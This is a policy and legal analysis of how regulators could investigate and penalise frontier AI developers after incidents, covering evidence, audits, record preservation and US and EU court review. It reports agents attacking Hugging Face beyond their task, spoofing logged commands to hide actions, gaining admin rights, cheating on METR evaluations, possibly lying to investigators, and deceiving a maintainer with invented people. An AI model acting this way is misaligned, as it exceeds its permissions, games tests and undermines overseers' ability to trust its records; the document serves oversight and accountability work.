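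The dates also can't show how much any investigation made testing safer. OpenAI had published its plans for stronger safeguards by the end of August, before Bonta's subpoena, and it paused training before Florida asked for an injunction. It may have acted because it expected legal trouble or because it was alarmed by the attack. Anthropic faces fewer public accusations, but that is no evidence that its precautions were adequate, since the Commission and the FTC are still investigating it.

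OpenAI admits that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic admits that its models breached three organisations. California's claims that OpenAI knowingly ran unsafe tests, misled the public and obstructed an investigation remain allegations. Official statements can also be imprecise about basic facts. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, whereas OpenAI describes the main model involved as an internal one that it was testing.

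Fifteen states other than California have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, a more modest step that could prove at least as important. American companies generally have to keep relevant evidence once they can expect a lawsuit, and the demand makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that it did not expect one. It is less clear whether "records" include the research model's weights, its settings and the software that ran the agents. OpenAI has said that it restricted access to the model, which suggests that it kept a copy at least for a time. The states should explicitly ask for a full model snapshot, because investigators cannot tell from logs of what the agents did in July whether they would do it again under the new safeguards.

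## What tests and audits can prove about a model

Most safety duties concern what a developer's staff did, so even a full snapshot of OpenAI's research model would not decide the cases against the company. Tests of a model matter when the charge is that it was dangerous, or when a regulator wants to restrict it.

### Public documents and the first finding

A regulator can often reach "reason to believe" by comparing a developer's safety framework with the developer's own account of an incident. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that California requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the risks of internal use.

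OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate the key findings of its incident account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Admissions in such a report are strong evidence because a company has little reason to invent its own failures. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports one such admission, that OpenAI was unaware its agents were hacking Hugging Face. If a developer had promised in its framework to monitor dangerous tests closely, an admission like that would justify an investigation.

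A clean report proves much less. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes the published incidents as a known undercount. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 percent of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases. If misbehaviour was equally common in the other 80 percent, the monitors could have caught at most a fifth of it. Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. A regulator should therefore ask how much a company monitored before giving any weight to a low incident count.

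### Broken procedures and dangerous models

To establish probable cause, the regulator needs evidence from inside the company: logs, internal messages, model snapshots and repeated tests. How much it needs depends on whether it is trying to prove that the company skipped a procedure or that the model was dangerous.

The regulator needs only the framework, the access logs and the evaluators' contract to show that Larkfield's staff used L-4 extensively before outside evaluators had tested it. Nobody has to run L-4, and the charge holds even if L-4 turns out to be harmless. A judge can decide what counts as "extensively" without any knowledge of machine learning.

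To prove that Pellgrave's P-2 was dangerous, the regulator would have to show that it tested the version customers used, that the result was repeatable, and that P-2 gave attackers something they could not get from other models. Even a test of the right weights can mislead, because a new tool, a looser filter or a changed system prompt can alter the risk while the model stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "configuration drift". It also warns that an auditor may approve a company's flagship product and never see a riskier internal model.

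It is easier to prove that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. One successful attack shows that the model can produce dangerous output, whereas a hundred failed attempts may show only that the testers were not very good at prompting.

Regulators can reasonably bring only procedural charges when they seek fines or most corrective orders. However, a company can protect itself against such charges by promising less in its framework. A missed procedure also does not justify suspending a model that people depend on, so the regulator needs at least preliminary evidence of danger to order a suspension.

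### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account of what the July agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had offered two days, but invited them back twice to clear up questions about the data and fill gaps in it.

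The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory, the system from which the agents installed software packages. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

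The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used the board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of them had impossible tasks. OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, whose creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to fool.

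The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. That would help prove what happened, but it is weak evidence of OpenAI's own intent, because a court would have to ask what the company's staff knew.

About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Sol's involvement helps the European Commission's case, though OpenAI could answer that this was not the product its customers use, because it had switched off Sol's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests.

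### What the investigation could not settle

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune gives the start date as 7 July, and nearly all the material the investigators read dates from then or later. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. California has to prove much of what was excluded to support its claims about unsafe testing, so the report would give the state far more useful evidence about the agents' conduct than about the company's.

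The evidence was also incomplete. The investigators could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' software containers had reset. The investigators think they had slightly over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

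In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents had also tampered with the record by "spoofing" commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. All the spoofing that Wijk and colleagues found was small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler cases. Courts are used to asking whether an employee altered a log, but in a case like this they would also have to ask whether the software under investigation had altered it.

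GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice to help investigate the attack because it had taken part in it. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to say plainly that a disguised code submission was malicious. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. A regulator should use a model from another developer for at least part of this work and have people check a random sample.

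OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing, apart from redactions noted in the report. On the LessWrong forum's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter argued that no other industry would call such an arrangement independent, since OpenAI could decline to invite the investigators next time. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let them return for more data.

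Both comments are fair. The report easily justifies opening a case. Before relying on it for probable cause, a regulator should collect the data again under its own rules. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The larger set came from a simple search for any ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the board's location. A regulator can write a rule like the second one into its demand and check whether the company followed it.

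### Eleven hours or 270

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before the attack. METR's "50% time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

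Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
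| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Suppose a developer's framework required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 24 hours. Sol would fall below that threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. The intervals around the 11.3-hour and 71-hour estimates both include 24 hours, so neither estimate would prove much even if everyone agreed on how to treat cheating.

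How a test should score cheating depends on the duty. Cheating should count as failure if the concern is whether a model can do honest software research, but a successful cheat is evidence of capability if the concern is whether the model can get around controls. Frameworks should therefore state the scoring rule along with the threshold, before anyone runs the test.

In court, the transcripts would be more useful than the time horizon. They show directly that Sol exploited its test environment, however METR counts the attempt. The three figures could also support a charge that a developer misled the public, if it knew all three and published only the lowest.

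METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, relying partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. Opposing lawyers would also point out that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions to get that approval, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and METR saw Sol reasoning about its test environment.

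### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran seven models through a hacking challenge 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

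Ten of 122 is 8.2 percent. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 4.5 to 14.4 percent. But one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not fully independent and the true uncertainty is probably wider.

The average also conceals large differences between models. Only one of the 10 runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

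| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval, if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The 8.2 percent figure is lower than the rate AISI observed for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and higher than the rate it observed for OpenAI's Sol, so a regulator that quoted it in a case against either company would misstate the result for that company's model. The intervals for the two models overlap, and the shared accounts further weaken the comparison.

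In a legal case, the study would be good evidence that Mythos 5 could deceive real people without instructions to do so. It can't establish how often this would happen to customers, who use models with the classifiers on. Anthropic could also blame the test, because AISI had not told the agents to avoid targeting people online, and some prompts wrongly led them to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. But some agents misbehaved even when the task was solvable, which weakens that defence.

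The study may have its greatest legal value in later cases. If a developer that has read it runs a similar test without live monitoring, the developer can hardly claim that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits of frontier developers by how much confidence they justify. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length and access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss | Rough cost |
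|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several model versions and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence and selective use of favourable results | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; all models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment and large undisclosed training runs | Collusion or compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
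| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections as well | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, "Frontier AI Auditing" recommended AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It described the two highest levels as not yet feasible.

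An AAL-1 report could support a first finding if it described an obvious gap between a company's policy and its documents. But an AAL-1 report would be a poor reason to drop a credible complaint, because auditors at that level take most of the company's statements on trust. AAL-2 would suit Pellgrave's case well, because auditors who reproduced some of the company's internal tests and read the logs would have a good chance of discovering that it ran the hacking test twice and published the lower score.

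Audit conclusions can become outdated within days or weeks. The proposal therefore ties each conclusion to a particular model version and configuration, and the certification lapses or drops a level after a material change. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference. A regulator could adopt both rules, as long as the company has a quick way to dispute them.

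### Who pays the auditor

Auditors may go easy on companies that hire them. Brundage and colleagues accept that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, require a break before people move between auditing and industry, and set up a non-profit body, with standards approved by government, to inspect the auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Several co-authors work at organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if audits became compulsory.

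Changing who pays auditors would not be enough. METR took no payment for the July investigation, but it needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building and read the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that while drafting and negotiating redactions they were conscious that companies might stop inviting outside researchers. An auditor with a legal right of access, or one appointed by the regulator, would not face that pressure.

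### Safe harbours and lighter penalties

A safe harbour protects people from legal action if they meet set conditions. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes the version used in computer security, which covers researchers who report flaws in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to have similar protection, including from losing their accounts, as long as they follow good practice and do not misuse what they learn. This protection would not excuse the developer, and Brundage and colleagues also warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

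The regulator could also reduce a developer's penalty for promptly disclosing its own breach, as the FEC does for self-reporting. For AI, a discount alone would favour the companies that look hardest for incidents only if those that barely look pay more when outsiders find the problem. The regulator could require companies to state what share of their agents' activity they monitor, and refuse the discount to any that monitor too little. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those logs would make it much easier to judge whether a disclosure was complete.

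The discount should apply to fines but not to corrective orders. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that granting broad legal immunity in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

### What to preserve on the first day

OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages materially, but cannot rule it out. A regulator that acted on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced its role, would have been too late to prevent any tampering. Developers should therefore have a standing duty to log hacking tests and store the logs on machines the agents cannot reach.

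When a credible report does arrive, the regulator should order the company to preserve:

- Every model version involved, including internal ones, and the keys to any encrypted copy. Otherwise nobody can repeat the test.
- The surrounding software and settings, such as system prompts, filters, tools and permissions. With different settings, a retest would measure a different system.
- Complete transcripts and server logs with exact times. Investigators can compare the two to find spoofed commands and establish who knew what when.
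- Shared systems that agents could write to, including package stores and caches. The July agents coordinated there, and ordinary clean-up could erase the messages.
- The test tasks, scoring code and results of every run, including abandoned ones. These would reveal an impossible task, a changed scoring rule or a second run like Pellgrave's.
- The training data, in searchable form. Pellgrave's case depends on whether P-2 had seen the answer to one task.
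- Internal messages, approvals and the safety framework in force that day. The company should switch off automatic deletion, because these records are the best evidence of what staff knew.

Cloud providers and outside evaluators should receive the same order for their own records, so that the regulator can check the company's copies against them.

The company can keep the files itself, which avoids moving valuable weights to a government server. It should give the regulator a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash months later would show that the file is the same one the company saved on the first day, but not that the company saved the right file. Within the first week, the regulator should therefore run a few known prompts through the preserved model, which can stay offline for everyone else, and compare the answers with the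 original logs.

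## What courts allow at each stage

A developer can ask a judge to cancel a regulator's finding, but American courts rarely intervene while the company's only burden is having to respond. They are far stricter with the government when it seeks money.

### The first finding

In July 1973, the FTC issued a complaint against Standard Oil of California and seven other oil companies, stating that it had reason to believe they were competing unfairly. Standard Oil sued, arguing that the commissioners had no such reason and had given in to political pressure over gasoline shortages. In *FTC v. Standard Oil of California* (1980), the Supreme Court held that judges could not review the complaint until the FTC issued a final order. The complaint only obliged the company to defend itself, and the Court regarded that expense as an ordinary burden of living under a government. The FTC dropped the case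 in 1981 without issuing a final order.

The EU's Court of Justice took much the same view in 1981, when IBM tried to challenge the Commission's written accusations in a competition case. Preliminary findings under the AI Act are similar, so a developer will probably have to wait for the final decision before it can sue.

Under the American rule, Pellgrave could not challenge the regulator's reason-to-believe finding in court just because the evidence about P-2 was thin. But the rule depends on the finding having no other legal effect. If a statute automatically restricted P-2 from the day of that finding, Pellgrave would have a strong argument for immediate review. Legislators should therefore keep the finding separate from any order that restricts a model, so that a judge can examine the order while the investigation continues.

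A company can go to court sooner if it argues that the agency's structure is unconstitutional. In 2020, the FTC began an in-house proceeding against Axon, a maker of police body cameras, over its 2018 purchase of a rival. Axon argued that the Constitution did not let the FTC act as both prosecutor and judge, or give its administrative law judges such strong protection from dismissal. In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed the company to take these objections straight to a federal district court, because a later appeal could not undo the harm of going through an illegitimate proceeding. The Court did not decide whether the objections were correct.

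Courts took more than three years to settle which court could hear Axon's argument. At the recent pace, more than 20 models would in turn lead Epoch AI's index in that time. A new AI agency with an unusual structure would invite such a lawsuit in its first big case, and frontier developers can easily afford one. Congress can reduce the risk by copying structures that courts have already accepted. It should also state that a developer must keep its evidence while it challenges the agency.

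### The right to a jury

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) imposed a $300,000 penalty on George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm for misleading investors, after a hearing before one of its own judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that they had a right to a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains the reasoning. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in civil suits that are "legal in nature", and a penalty meant to punish is the most important sign of such a suit. Securities fraud also closely resembles common-law fraud. The Court recognises an exception for "public rights", which covers matters such as immigration and patents, and has applied it to some statutory duties with no common-law equivalent.

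A charge that Pellgrave published a misleading test score closely resembles fraud, so a federal agency very probably could not fine the company for it without a jury. Careless testing resembles negligence, another old common-law claim. A late incident report has no obvious common-law equivalent, which gives the agency a better argument for imposing the fine itself. But the justices said in *Jarkesy* that courts must apply the exception with care, so Congress would take a risk by building a penalty system on it.

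The Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, so California could let an agency fine frontier developers directly, as its privacy agency already fines other businesses. The fines would be subject to the jury rights in the state's constitution.

### A notice followed by a penalty order

In 2018, news reports revealed that a Missouri sheriff had obtained people's phone locations by uploading irrelevant documents in place of the required legal authorisation. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated the phone companies that had sold the data. In 2020 it sent AT&T and Verizon notices of apparent liability, which set out the suspected violations and the facts behind them. The companies replied in writing. In 2024 the FCC reduced Verizon's penalty and ordered Verizon to pay about $47 million and AT&T about $57 million.

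Both companies paid and then appealed, relying on *Jarkesy*. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the procedure by eight votes to one, reasoning that these orders do not oblige anyone to pay. The FCC cannot seize a company's assets, charge interest or hold an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. To collect the money, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case to a jury without relying on the FCC's findings. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties from a person's wages.

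An AI regulator could therefore send Pellgrave a notice, consider its reply about the eighth task, and publish an order that names the violation and the penalty. Pellgrave could refuse to pay and wait for the government to sue. The order would still pressure the company, since its customers would read it. AT&T and Verizon argued that such damage to their reputations entitled them to a jury, but the Supreme Court answered that an indictment does similar damage before any trial.

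The drawback is that the Justice Department does not have to sue, so Pellgrave might spend five years under a published accusation and never get a trial. It could instead pay and appeal, but appeals judges defer to the agency on the facts, and Pellgrave's defence depends on a fact about its training data. Justice Clarence Thomas, the lone dissenter, noted that when AT&T and Verizon paid, no carrier had ever received a jury trial in such a case. He accepted the majority's reading of the law for future cases, but wanted to give the two companies another chance because they had received orders that payment "shall be made" within 30 days.

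A deadline would remove much of this unfairness. Under one hydropower law, the energy regulator can go to court if a company has not paid within 60 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI law could go further and require the government either to sue within 60 days of a refusal to pay or to withdraw the order.

Some commentators worry that, under this design, Justice Department lawyers will turn down cases an agency considers strong, while others expect only a small increase in the lawyers' work. With so few frontier developers, the number of cases is unlikely to be a problem, but the department's priorities could be. Congress could avoid depending on the department by letting the AI agency file its own lawsuits.

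Another proposal would let the company choose between the agency's judge and a federal court, giving up its right to a jury if it chose the agency. The Congressional Research Service thinks the FCC ruling arguably supports this. Pellgrave might welcome the choice, because a specialist judge could understand the dispute over leaked answers faster than a jury. But a guilty developer that wanted to delay would choose the court, so the option would not speed up every case.

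### Commissioners whom the President can dismiss

President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The FTC's statute allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the restriction was unconstitutional, because the FTC exercises executive power and the President must be able to dismiss those who exercise it for him. They overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected the FTC's commissioners.

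The majority counted writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive powers. An AI commission that enforced safety duties would need at least one of these powers, so the President could very probably fire its members at will. Reserving seats for both parties would not help much because, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent, a President can get around such a rule by firing every commissioner from the other party. The FTC had only two members left when the Court ruled.

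A rule that requires a fixed number of votes is harder to get around. The FEC needs four votes to open a case, so if a President dismissed all three commissioners from the opposing party, the remaining three could not open one. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists quorum and supermajority rules among the options still open to Congress, but warns that they may stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. An AI law should require a fixed number of votes, such as four, because a required share of the sitting members would become easier to reach with each dismissal.

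Such a rule restrains partisan attacks, but a President could still protect a friendly developer by leaving the commission without a quorum, as the FEC has been since April 2025. The President could also try to fill the opposing party's seats with nominal independents, although the Senate would have to confirm them.

Experts differ on how far the ruling reaches. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of its language is "exceptionally broad", and the newspaper reports that she is concerned the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious, noting that the majority did not explicitly address officials whom agency heads appoint. On the broad reading, a President could dismiss a government employee who tests frontier AI models for reporting an unwelcome result.

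The ruling may leave room for an independent investigator. The majority contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only assist Congress. An AI incident board that investigated and published reports, but had no power to punish, might therefore have members whom the President could not dismiss at will. That room may be small, however, since Sotomayor lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the bodies likely to lose their independence.

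The decision does not affect state regulators, because it concerns the President's powers under the federal Constitution. It would also change little about emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, since the President can already dismiss the Secretary of Commerce.

### When a regulator refuses to act

Courts usually let stand an agency's decision not to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review such a refusal, because an agency has to decide how to spend its limited resources. An employee who sued because an agency did not act on their complaint about a frontier developer would normally lose for the same reason.

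Congress can change this by statute, as it did when it let complainants challenge the FEC's dismissals. But in 2021 a federal appeals court in Washington sharply limited that right. A watchdog group had complained that the nonprofit New Models should have registered as a political committee. The commissioners split evenly, which ended the case. The commissioners who voted against proceeding gave a long legal analysis and briefly mentioned their prosecutorial discretion at the end. The court held that this mention was enough to prevent review. Other judges on the same court have disputed the ruling.

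If legislators want judges to review dismissals of AI complaints, they should require written reasons and specify which ones are acceptable. A judge can check reasons such as "we found no breach" or "the breach was minor" against the file, but not a bare reference to discretion. If a dismissal fails review, the judge should probably send the case back for a new decision within a set time instead of ordering a lawsuit, because the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision treated the choice of which cases to pursue, and how aggressively, as part of the executive's power.

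Complainants who sue the FEC or the alleged violator must also show a concrete injury, as must anyone who sues in federal court. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters met this test because the FEC's dismissal of their complaint had denied them donor information that, on their view of the law, should have been public. A researcher who could not get a safety report that the law required Pellgrave to publish might succeed on similar grounds, but someone who was merely worried about P-2 probably would not.

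### How the EU court reviews a fine

A Commission fine under the AI Act is binding without a trial, and a developer that wants to challenge it must go to court, normally within two months. In the meantime, it must usually pay the fine or provide a bank guarantee. The developer has no right to a jury, but the Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. In 2007, for example, EU judges slightly raised a cartel fine on the chemical company BASF.

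This appeal would be better for Pellgrave than the American one for companies that pay first, because the judges could reconsider both the evidence about the eighth task and the size of the fine. It would be worse than the jury trial available to companies that refuse to pay, because Pellgrave would have to put up the money first. The risk of a higher fine should discourage some weak appeals.

EU law is less helpful to a complainant. The EU treaties allow lawsuits against an institution that unlawfully fails to act, but the Commission has wide discretion over which cases to open. A business that builds on P-2 would probably struggle to force the Commission to investigate.

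### Orders from the agency and penalties from a court

The American rulings favour letting a federal agency investigate, make findings and issue corrective orders, while a court imposes any penalty that the company refuses to pay. Corrective orders do not require a jury, because the right to a jury covers the kinds of cases that courts of law used to hear, and injunctions came from courts of equity, which sat without juries. The agency could therefore order Pellgrave to switch on P-2's filter, and ask a court for penalties if Pellgrave disobeyed. The FTC's orders already work roughly this way.

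Congress could fit Trahan's proposed corrective orders into this division, as long as the Commerce Department did not collect the penalties itself. In-house fines would let the government finish a case sooner, which is the main attraction of the European system. But a federal agency that tried to copy that system might spend years defending its powers in court and lose more time than it would have saved by avoiding jury trials.

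This division protects companies unevenly. Pellgrave could demand a jury trial before paying a $1 million penalty, but not before obeying an order to withdraw P-2, even though withdrawal might cost it hundreds of times as much. A statute that allows withdrawal orders should therefore guarantee a hearing before a judge within days.
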